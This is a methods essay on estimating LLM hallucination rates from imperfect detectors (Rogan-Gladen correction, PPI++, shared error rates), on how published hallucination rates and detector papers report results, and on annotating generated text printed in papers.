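*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) applied the correction to four language models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. A recommendation counted as hallucinated if its title was not in the catalogue. The detector was a language model that compared each title with eight catalogue entries, and Ravikumar estimated its error rates from 201 human labels. For toys, the detector flagged 49.3% to 61.0% of recommendations, depending on the model, and the corrected hallucination rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%.

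For films, the flagged shares were between 0.6% and 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. The published figures imply one false alarm among 40 sound films, or 2.5%, and three of the flagged shares were below that. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the labelled sample, which contained only three hallucinated films, but the false-positive rate is estimated from the sound films. When hallucinations are rare, a developer therefore needs many labelled sound answers to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

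A detector can misjudge many individual answers and still give roughly the right hallucination rate. Ravikumar's detector mislabelled 17 of 78 toys, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, so it counted only one hallucination too many. A common text-matching rule found only about 6% of the toys missing from the catalogue, while the human annotator found 51% missing. The detector's errors cancel only near one hallucination rate, so a comparison with a much better or much worse model could still be inaccurate.

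### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They count correct answers as positive, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity here and their "specificity" is the sensitivity. J is the same either way. In the notation of this section, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

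[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/h + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s] / J²

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of answers that only the detector has graded, and h and s are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the human-labelled sample. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.

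Suppose the detector flags 240 of 1,000 answers, and people label 200 others chosen at random. The detector flagged 32 of the 40 answers they labeled hallucinated and 16 of the 160 they labeled sound. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated hallucination rate of 20%, with an interval from about 13% to 27%. Running the detector on a million answers would reduce the margin of error only from 7.4 points to 6.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

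An interval that ignores the detector's errors would run from about 21% to 27%, which looks more precise but misses the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where the detector's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers bring the interval below 10 points for a detector with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity that flags 70% of the answers. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is exactly 100% and the formula cuts the interval off there. Even so, under the formula, an interval that narrow appears to require nearly 200 labelled answers of each kind, hallucinated and sound. If half the answers were hallucinated, 100 of each kind would give the same detector an interval about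 18 points wide.

The correction can be less precise than ignoring the detector. In the example with 200 random labels, the labels alone give a rate of 20% with a margin of 5.5 points, while the correction has a margin of 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, and found that human labels alone gave lower variance than the correction for all seven. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction did better with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The correction is most attractive when a developer can reuse existing labels.

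### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the share of unlabelled answers that the detector flags and subtracts the detector's average error on the labelled sample, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. In the labelled sample above, the detector flagged 24% of answers and people found hallucinations in 20%, so the detector's rate was 4 percentage points too high. If it flags 27% of the unlabelled answers, the estimated hallucination rate is 27 − 4, or 23%.

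A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the detector counts:

r = labelled rate + λ × (flagged share of unlabelled answers − flagged share of labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the detector. PPI++ sets λ to the value that minimises the variance, here about 0.51, so the estimate is 20% + 0.51 × 3 points, or about 21.5%.

These are the 95% margins for 200 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled answers, when the detector flags 24% of both sets:

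| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 points |

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an "effective sample size", the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. Here, 200 labels used with PPI++ have an effective sample size of about 310.

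Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction is never more precise than ordinary prediction-powered inference, provided the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 human preferences, and used a tenth of the preferences as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and added little to the human labels. An ordinary interval from those 40 to 50 labels alone would have been about as narrow as the PPI++ interval.

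### Reusing error rates for another model

Prediction-powered inference keeps its advantage only if the labelled answers come from the model under study. Suppose a developer labels answers from the first model, which has a true rate of 20%, and uses them to estimate the rate of the second, which has a true rate of 10% and a flagged share of 17%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference subtracts the 4 points by which flags overstated the first model's rate and gives 13%. PPI++ gives about 16%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 10%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many answers are hallucinated.

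Lee and colleagues allow one set of error rates to serve for several test sets, assuming that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the answer is correct. This saves a good deal of labelling, but the assumption is strong. They acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could also affect a judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

Even a small difference in the detector's error rates between models can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose the second model writes more clearly, and the detector's specificity on its answers is 95% instead of 90%. The model's true rate is still 10%, but its flagged share is now 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5%. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives (0.125 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 3.6%. The developer would report that hallucinations had fallen by more than 80%, when they had only halved.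 With the right specificity, the correction gives 0.075/0.75, or 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. The study used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in several subjects, and LLM judges read their reasoning with the final answer removed. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models. These are the estimated shares of wrong answers in biology, with Mistral Large as judge:

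| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 points |
| Flagged share | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (+7.9 to +17.3) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (+19.4 to +49.3) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 (−52.8 to +63.5) |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 19.4% | 33.5% | −14.2 (−19.5 to −9.0) |

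The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences do not match exactly. Gemma made fewer errors than Qwen, but the shared correction makes it look worse by 33 points, with an interval far from zero. The flagged shares also make Gemma look worse, but by a smaller margin. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction again makes Gemma look worse, by 21.8 points.

The judge's specificity explains most of this. Mistral Large wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction therefore treated nearly all of Gemma's false alarms as real errors, then divided by a J of only 0.38. PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap about three times too large, and its interval excludes the true difference. Only the correction with separate error rates has an interval that includes the true difference, but that interval is too wide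 to be useful.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a corrected rate. This check clearly showed a problem in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The problem was harder to see in mathematics, where the judges' J values did not differ significantly between the models. The models' true error rates were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction gave Gemma an excess of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

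A check on J can therefore reveal a bad comparison, but passing the check doesn't establish that a comparison is sound. In the invented example, J is 0.70 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. With 200 random labels for each model, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.22 on either side of the estimate, so it would nearly always include zero, even though using the same error rates for both models turns 10% into 3.6%.

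Lee and colleagues' algebra is correct, but Fiedler's results show that the assumption of shared error rates can fail badly with ordinary models and judges. A developer who wants to use the same error rates for several models should have to show that the rates match, which requires labeled outputs from each model. Once those labels exist, PPI++ will usually make better use of them.

Fiedler advises authors to state whether a rate is corrected, by which method, and whether the labels came from each model or from only one. They should also report the number of labels, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and confidence intervals, noting which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. When comparing models, they should include the difference in J. If J is low or differs between the models, they should weaken their claim rather than choose the method that gives the most favourable result.

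*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) takes another approach to the similar problem of estimating how much web text AI has written. Its statistical model estimates the detectors' error rates together with the share of AI text, and lets those error rates vary between groups of pages. It therefore doesn't assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same for all pages, but it still needs some pages whose authorship is known.

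### When the mix of errors changes

A detector's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of hallucination, so it can change when the mix changes, even if the detector does not. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) measured the sensitivity of a detector that looked for unsupported claims in summaries of financial texts. They compared its flags with human labels on which two annotators agreed.

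| Kind of error | Example | Hallucinations missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 13.0% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 3.8% |
| Claim that implies a quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 12.0% |

Leaving out the cases the annotators disagreed on probably makes the software look better than it was, since those cases are likely the hardest. The annotators disagreed about whether "USD 3.3 billion" should also count as an amount without a currency, so some of the 34 misses may reflect the definition more than the software.

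Suppose a detector caught 99% of currency errors and 53% of other errors. If 80% of a model's hallucinations involved currency, the detector's sensitivity would be about 90%. If only 20% did, its sensitivity would be about 62%. With a specificity of 90% and a true hallucination rate of 20% in both cases, the flagged share would fall from 26% to 20.4%. Correcting the 20.4% with the earlier sensitivity of 90% would give an estimated hallucination rate of about 13%. The model would appear to hallucinate a third less, although its errors had only shifted toward types the detector misses more often.

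*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar gap for another detector. With false alarms limited to 30%, the detector caught 58% of one kind of hallucination and 92% of another on the same set of trivia questions.

Li and Liu's results also support Fiedler's concern about specificity. Six of the seven false alarms about currency amounts came from the original model, which had copied real figures from the source, and one came from the versions trained further on financial data. For real company filings that contained figures, the software flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries for currency errors, and Li and Liu attribute these flags to correctly copied amounts. A correction that used the same false-positive rate for every model would therefore be wrong for all of them.

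### What a published hallucination rate counts

Two published "hallucination rates" may differ because their authors divided by different totals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes one for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to penalise wrong guesses, which many benchmarks reward. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as

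incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. This is different from how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate by the firm's definition was therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%. The next table compares these results, assuming no partial answers, with those of an invented model that has much lower accuracy but usually declines to answer.

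| Out of 100 questions | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 9 |
| Declined | 9 | 81 |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12% | 9% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 13% | 47% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 57% | 10% |

The cautious model looks far better on the last measure and far worse on the one above it. Both measures are legitimate. The last one suits a developer who wants to know whether a model declines when it lacks the answer. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' own list, at 8%, but that figure alone does not show how many questions the model can answer.

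The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted. Ravikumar counts recommended titles, while Li and Liu count summaries that contain at least one error of a given kind. If each summary makes 20 claims and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 18% of summaries will contain a false claim. A developer could truthfully report a hallucination rate of either 1% or 18% for the same model.

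## Reporting a detector's results

Papers that introduce or compare detectors usually include caveats about what the scores can show, often in a limitations or ethics section near the end. Six papers from 2026 all have sensible caveats, but their titles and abstracts aren't always consistent with them.

### What authors warn against

The most common warning is that a low risk score does not prove an answer true. *HALT*, whose detector uses the probabilities of a model's 20 most likely tokens at each step, cautions against using any current detector where people may take a low score as a guarantee. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* presents Z-FMN, which scores pairs of linked words in an answer, such as "fire" and "extinguish". The paper warns that a pair can be wrong even when Z-FMN rates it as well supported.

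*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista et al., 2026) describes its score as a risk signal rather than a direct test of truth, and explains how it can mislead. The score counts the directions in which a model's activations vary strongly as it reads a text. Specifically, it is the number of singular values of the activation matrix that are at least 1/τ times the largest, for a chosen τ. A long or complex text can raise the count even if every claim in it is true. The count can also stay low for a false text if the model has no information that contradicts it, for example if it has wrongly learned that Emmy Noether was born in 1884. This explanation is more useful than a bare warning because users can tell from it when to distrust a high score and when to distrust a low one.

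A second warning is that a claim can be supported by its source and still be false. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* gives this warning about its detector, HallDetect, but wrongly describes a high score as consistency with the source. Under the paper's formula, a high score means a higher risk of hallucination, so the score needs no reversing. Each claim gets its highest probability of entailment minus its highest probability of contradiction, and the response gets 1 minus the geometric mean of those values. Two claims at 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6, so the response scores 0.4 and is not flagged, because the threshold is 0.5. If any claim is at or below zero, the response scores 1. A reader who took the warning literally would trust the responses that HallDetect flags.

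Three papers report limits of their labels. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, trained a classifier called LOTUS on compressed activations. They labeled an answer correct if its average ROUGE-L score was at least 0.7 or if its score on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity, exceeded 0.5. They acknowledge that the labels inherit the biases of both measures and report how well the labels agree with a separate judge model. *HALT* takes its labels from older datasets. For its reasoning tasks, a manual check of samples agreed with about 90% of the labels checked. *OpenHalDet*, which compares 16 existing detectors, used GPT-4o-mini to assign labels and notes that they depend on how complete and accurate the reference answers are.

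Benchmark results may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Sharma and colleagues write that accuracy on their benchmarks does not imply reliability in deployment, in other languages or in other subjects. *OpenHalDet* limits its claims to the Llama and Qwen models it tested. *HALT* reports that the macro-F1 of its Llama detector, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when the detector received Qwen's token probabilities instead of Llama's. Random guessing in the right proportions would score 0.507.

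### Whether the headlines respect the warnings

The Z-number abstract reports its results best. It defines hallucinations as statements that the retrieved sources do not support, then reports an AUROC of 0.793 for hallucinated links on 1,350 RAGTruth answers from three open models, and gives its margins over named alternatives. But it omits two less favorable results. A plain average of the same three signals reached 0.787, and the AUROC for whole answers was only 0.672.

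HallDetect has "factuality checking" in its title, but it distinguishes factuality from faithfulness and says it targets faithfulness. Its abstract also describes the detector as stable across the three models that extract claims. This is fair for news summaries, where F1 ranged from 0.734 to 0.771, but F1 on biomedical questions ranged from 0.455 to 0.672.

Raimondi and colleagues call the D-Score a "strong" signal in their abstract, but its AUROCs in the main tests ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, even with the best-performing layer for each model. They also write that it improved every metric on RAGTruth for all three models, though their table shows an exception. For Llama-3-8B, when about 5% of sound responses were flagged, the older Hidden Score caught 15.8% of the hallucinated responses and the D-Score caught 12.9%.

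The *HALT* abstract reports that the detector "matches or surpasses" a larger one called Lettuce. This holds for the pooled test set, where HALT's macro-F1 was 0.670 and Lettuce's was 0.640, but on RAGTruth alone Lettuce led by 0.800 to 0.657. The abstract also mentions eight "LLM families", but the paper tested eight models from three families. It describes the input as an LLM's generation, although the main results come from running text from various sources through Llama. The limitations section discloses this, but a reader of the abstract would expect a test on Llama's own answers.

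Sharma and colleagues claim that LOTUS improves on recent methods. It beat HARP, one of the trained methods, in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Against ACT-ViT, a stronger one, it had four clear leads, two near-ties and two losses. In one near-tie, LOTUS led by 0.18 points on a result whose standard deviation over five trials was 5.24.

The *OpenHalDet* abstract makes no claim about any detector's score, but it calls its labelling "truthfulness annotation", which is more than a comparison with reference answers can establish. Many detectors performed close to chance, yet none of the more than 500 AUROCs in the paper's main results table is below 0.5. Chance alone should have put some below 0.5. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed scores that gave an AUROC below 0.5, as Cherif did.

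### What STARD-AI asks of medical studies

Medical researchers have faced similar problems for longer. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, lists what a study of a medical test should report. In September 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a version for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) developed it from a literature review, a survey of experts, work with patients and a consensus process with more than 240 participants. It adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version of STARD, covering datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and algorithmic bias. The plan for the project, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms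 without AI-specific reporting rules, so readers were poorly placed to judge or compare the algorithms.

The first item on the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist is to report at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. Of the five 2026 papers that introduce a detector, only the Z-number paper would meet this requirement. The others use comparisons such as "outperforms" without a figure for accuracy.

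The checklist also includes the test's intended use and place in a workflow. Many false alarms are acceptable when a detector ranks claims for a reviewer, but not when it blocks answers automatically. The Z-number paper describes the ranking use in detail. Z-FMN runs after the model has answered, and a person checks the riskiest links first.

Several items from the 2015 version apply to detectors almost unchanged. Authors describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, which for the D-Score means giving the model, the layer, τ and the cut-off. They also describe the reference standard, the procedure that determines who has the disease, and explain why they chose it. In a detector study, the reference standard is the labelling rule.

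Under STARD, researchers should also report whether they fixed the threshold in advance or explored several, because the best threshold for one set of patients usually performs worse on another. The same applies to choosing a layer. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed detector would need a layer chosen on separate data, though they report that the choice makes little difference.

STARD calls for a description of the population, including how patients entered the study and what happened to unclear results. These choices are easy to miss in detector studies. *OpenHalDet* leaves out answers in which the model abstained. Sharma and colleagues trained LOTUS only on questions for which at least one of ten replies was correct, then included the remaining questions in the test. Finally, STARD calls for a table of test results against the reference standard and accuracy estimates with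 confidence intervals.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Detector researchers do not always agree on what counts as a hallucination, whereas doctors who disagree about a biopsy slide usually agree on which disease they are looking for. The answer "1882, in Erlangen" is hallucinated under one labelling rule but not under another. Two studies can therefore measure different things even if both describe their reference standards completely.

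Many detectors rely on the model that wrote the answer, so a wrong year in its training data can cause both the error and the low risk score. A laboratory that measures PSA, by contrast, plays no part in causing prostate cancer. Under STARD, a report should state whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the test result, but withholding that result doesn't help if two language models learned the same mistake.

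The unit of measurement is also less settled than in medicine, where studies usually count patients, though some count lesions. In the Z-number study, 7.4% of links were hallucinated, but 51% of answers contained a hallucination. A reader who applies the link-level AUROC to whole answers will expect too much of the detector.

A detector study can also go out of date much faster than a study of a blood test, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while the patients at a clinic change slowly. But repeating a detector study costs far less and puts no patient at risk, so there is less excuse for never testing a detector on new answers.

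### A reporting list

Authors could fit the following list into half a page.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Target: factual correctness or faithfulness, and the unit scored | The same answer can pass one test and fail the other. |
| Labels: who or what assigned them, the rule, and agreement with people on a sample | A detector can score well by sharing the labels' errors. |
| Models and dates: the model that answered, the model that scored, any judge, and when each ran | A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name. |
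| Prevalence of hallucinated items | Precision and F1 depend on it. |
| Threshold, layer and score direction: how and on which data the authors chose them | Choices made on the test data make a detector look better than it is. |
| Error rates: the counts of right and wrong flags, sensitivity and specificity, each rate with an interval | Readers need them to work out what a flag means on their own answers. |
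| Simple baselines: answer length, a rule based on the task, and a plain average of the same signals | They show how much the new method adds. |
| Results on a new dataset and a new model | A detector may have learned features of its training set. |
| Known blind spots, with a miss rate for each | An average can hide errors that the detector almost never catches. |

A paper that uses the flags to estimate a model's hallucination rate should also report the corrected rate and its method.

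Reporting prevalence, the share of answers that are hallucinated, takes only one number and can change how readers interpret a whole results table. If the prevalence is p, a program that flags every answer has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.67 when half the answers are hallucinated and 0.33 when a fifth are. HallDetect's best F1 on dialogue summaries was 0.362, and only 22% of its flags were correct in that test. If a fifth of the summaries were unfaithful, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.33, which is nearly as high.

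Confidence intervals should account for errors clustering within answers. Z-FMN's AUROC of 0.793 comes from 201,782 links, but those links belong to only 1,350 answers. The study therefore resampled whole answers and got an interval from 0.774 to 0.811. A standard formula that treats the links as independent would give a margin of about 0.004 on each side, less than a quarter of the reported margin.

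*HALT* includes two useful baselines. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the detector. A text classifier trained on the same data reached a macro-F1 of 0.619, compared with 0.670 for the detector. These comparisons make it much less likely that the detector merely measures length or wording.

Sharma and colleagues add another control, which compares only answers to the same question. Ordinary AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a detector can do well by separating hard questions from easy ones. On the same-question test, a detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5. On TruthfulQA with a Qwen model, HARP's score fell from 0.775 on ordinary AUROC to 0.678 on the same-question test, and LOTUS's fell from 0.878 to 0.821. The same-question score is the relevant one for a user choosing among several replies to one question.

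### Three claims rewritten

Suppose an article cites SAPLMA's result on HaluBench and says that the detector "identifies false answers with 91% accuracy". An exact version would be: "On HaluBench, whose labels measure support by a source text, SAPLMA gave the hallucinated answer the higher risk score in about 91% of pairs (AUROC 0.91), using activations from Llama-3.3-70B." A second sentence should add that the benchmark's builders prepared most of the wrong answers with the help of other models.

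A report could replace the D-Score's "strong hidden-state signal" with "On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the D-Score had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation and 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth summaries, using the best layer for each model." Readers can then decide whether the signal is strong. If each pair has one hallucinated output and one that isn't, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

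"Factuality checking" should be described as checking faithfulness to the source, and the description needs a number. HallDetect's result on news summaries could read, "With a threshold of 0.5, HallDetect flagged 96% to 100% of the summaries that people had judged unfaithful to the article, and 58% to 64% of its flags were correct." From this, an editor can expect few misses and many false alarms, which can't be seen from the F1 of 0.734 to 0.771.

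### Do caveats change anything?

All six papers contain caveats, but most still have a title or abstract that claims too much. Readers may also skip the caveats. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, permanent notices that a chatbot can make mistakes did not work. A warning that applies to every detector probably has little effect on how people use any one of them.

 

Specific caveats are more useful than general ones. *HALT*'s lower score on another model's probabilities gives a developer a reason to train a new detector, whereas a general remark about limited generalisation is easy to ignore. It also matters where caveats appear. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress the quality of abstracts because abstracts influence researchers' decisions. They also cite evidence that reporting guidelines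 can make papers more complete, especially when researchers know about the guidelines. More complete papers do not guarantee better decisions, but readers can't allow for a low prevalence or a threshold tuned on the test data unless they know about it.

A paper can also be so cautious that a useful detector sounds useless, for example when it lists a dozen limitations without indicating which ones matter. Exact figures usually make the detector's usefulness clearer. In the Z-number study, checking the fifth of links with the highest risk scores found 60% of all hallucinated links, compared with 50% when ranking the links with SelfCheckGPT. Checking a random fifth would find about 20%. An editor can plan work around these figures more easily than around a phrase like "state of the art".

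Exact reporting can also show that a method that needs little computing time is good enough. In *OpenHalDet*'s tests with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.66 over 17 datasets, and a version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.68. In a separate timing test on up to 100 examples, perplexity took 4.5 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds. Many developers would reasonably accept the slightly lower score to cut computing time to about a hundredth.

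## Showing generated text in a paper

Papers about language models include many of the models' answers in figures, tables, appendices and released datasets. Suppose an appendix lists a hundred questions with a model's replies and highlights in red every reply that a detector flagged. It gives Emmy Noether's birth year as "1884", with a score of 0.08 and no highlight. She was born in 1882, but nobody compared the reply with a biography. A reader who needs the year could easily copy the wrong one, because the highlighting makes it look as if someone had checked the list and marked the errors.

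A green tick for low scores, or a column headed "verified", makes this mistake more likely. People also often load a dataset without reading the paper, so a field such as "hallucinated: no" may be all they see. If the value came from a detector, "detector flag: no" would be more accurate.

### Four states of a printed output

Authors can prevent the misunderstanding by stating what they did with each output. The table shows what they can claim about the reply "1884" in each case.

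| State of the output | What the authors did | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Copied it from the model | The model gave this reply. |
| Scored by a detector only | Ran a detector on it | The detector gave the reply 0.08, below its threshold of 0.5. |
| Compared with a reference answer | Applied a labelling rule to the reply and the benchmark's answer | The reply does not match the benchmark's answer, "1882". |
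| Checked by a person against a named source | Looked up the claim | The year is wrong. Auguste Dick's biography of Noether gives 1882. |

An LLM judge that sees no source counts as a detector here, however good it is. Comparing the text with a reference answer supports a stronger claim, but any error in the reference carries over to the result, and the comparison may miss false details that the reference doesn't mention.

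Authors can call a claim in generated text true or false only if someone has checked that claim against a source. One output can therefore contain true, false and unchecked claims. A caption might say that the authors checked only the dates in a biography.

A paper should report the detector's result separately even after a person has checked the answer. If it prints "1884" with both "score 0.08, no flag" and "wrong year", readers can see that the detector missed an error. With only a red mark, they couldn't tell whether a person or the detector found the problem.

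### A biography with two errors

Here is an invented example of a model's output:

> Emmy Noether was born in Erlangen in 1884. She moved to Göttingen in 1915, where David Hilbert supported her appointment, as Hartwig and Stein describe in *The Göttingen Algebra Letters* (1971). From 1933 she taught at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania.

A vague caption might read, "Example output. Language models can make mistakes, so this text may contain inaccuracies." This is true, but it doesn't identify which claims are wrong. The biography makes six claims, counting the citation, and four of them are right. Readers who have only this caption may accept the two errors or dismiss the four correct claims.

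The authors could print this instead:

> Emmy Noether was born in Erlangen in 1884 **(wrong; she was born in 1882)**. She moved to Göttingen in 1915, where David Hilbert supported her appointment, as Hartwig and Stein describe in *The Göttingen Algebra Letters* (1971) **(no such book found)**. From 1933 she taught at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania.
>
> *Caption:* This is the complete output of Model M, version 2.1, on 4 May 2026, at temperature 0.7. The notes in bold are ours. Appendix B gives the prompt. We generated 50 biographies and chose this one because it contains two kinds of error. On 6 May 2026 the second author checked the text against Auguste Dick's *Emmy Noether, 1882–1935*, which supports the four unmarked claims. We searched CrossRef, OpenAlex and WorldCat for the 1971 book and found no record. Detector D did not flag the text because its risk score of 0.12 was below the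 threshold of 0.5.

The notes come directly after the errors, so they remain when someone copies the sentence or prints the page in black and white, while red highlighting might be lost. The claim about Hilbert has no note because it is true, even though the model supported it with a book that nobody can find.

In a note on a false reference, "no such book found" is more exact than "invented", because no catalogue is complete. When a reference names a journal, volume and page, the checker can often settle the matter by looking in that issue. The note should also distinguish an invented work from a real one with wrong details. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from the NeurIPS 2025 papers. About two-thirds were complete fabrications, and 27% had some corrupted details. A reader can still find the source behind many of the corrupted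 references if the note gives the correct details.

### What the caption should disclose

Readers can learn how an output was generated from the model's version, the date, the prompt and the sampling settings, but they can rarely use these details to reproduce it exactly. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that even a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose its most probable token at each step, doesn't guarantee the same text twice. The paper compares logs of prompts and responses to interview transcripts, since a person might also answer differently two months later. Authors should therefore save the raw output on the day they generate it.

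Readers also need to know how the authors selected their examples. If 5% of a model's biographies contain an invented citation, a batch of 50 will include at least one such biography about 92% of the time. Printing that biography shows what the error looks like, but not how common it is. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, ten independent replies will include at least one correct reply about 97% of the time. Printing only the best reply makes the model look far more reliable than it is.

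Calling examples "random" is also incomplete unless the paper says whether they were drawn from the flagged answers or from all answers. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) treats omitting results as a breach of scientific integrity if the omission makes the research misleading, whether or not that was intended. A one-sided set of examples could fall under this rule if the paper presents them as typical.

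Authors should state in the caption who checked the outputs and what they used. "The authors verified the outputs" could mean that a specialist read the sources or that a student compared each answer with a benchmark's answer key.

### Outputs that need more care

**Edited text.** Authors often shorten outputs to fit a page. They should mark every cut and put the full text in an appendix, because a detector's score applies to the text the detector was given. Removing extra details can also change a judge's label, as Valjakka and colleagues found. Silently correcting an output is worse than silently shortening it, because printing 1882 when the model wrote 1884 misreports the result.

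**Facts that change**

An answer that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics was right in 2023 but wrong by late 2024, so the caption should say when the model answered and when the answer was checked. If the authors judge the answer by what was true on the day the model gave it, they should say so.

**Real people.** If a model falsely accuses a living person of a crime, reprinting the accusation with the name spreads it, and people who copy the text may leave out the note that it is false. Authors can usually replace the name with "Person A" and state that they did so, since the example rarely depends on who the person is. Replacing the name matters even more in a dataset, where a search for the name can bring up the accusation without any caption. In some countries, repeating a false accusation can also create legal risk.

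**Medical and legal answers.** If a paper shows a generated answer with a wrong dose, the correction should appear beside it, not in an appendix, and someone with the relevant training should check the answer. The caption for a legal answer should give the court as well as the date, because an answer such as "twelve jurors" can be right in one court and wrong in another.

### What current rules require

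NeurIPS has the broadest rule. It makes authors responsible for all text, figures and references, requires them to ensure "that all content is correct", and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of its code of conduct. Taken literally, this would stop a paper on hallucination from printing an example of a hallucination. The organisers surely don't intend that, but they state no exception for quoted outputs. The 2026 paper checklist includes questions on whether the abstract's claims match the results, whether new datasets have adequate documentation, and whether the paper describes any language model that forms an important part of the method. It has no question about whether anyone checked the outputs that a paper prints.

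The programme chairs of ACL describe a citation as "a formal assertion of a relationship between works". By that definition, authors who quote a model's false reference and label it as false are not citing it. They should keep it out of their own bibliography, where screening software and citation indexes would treat it as one of their citations.

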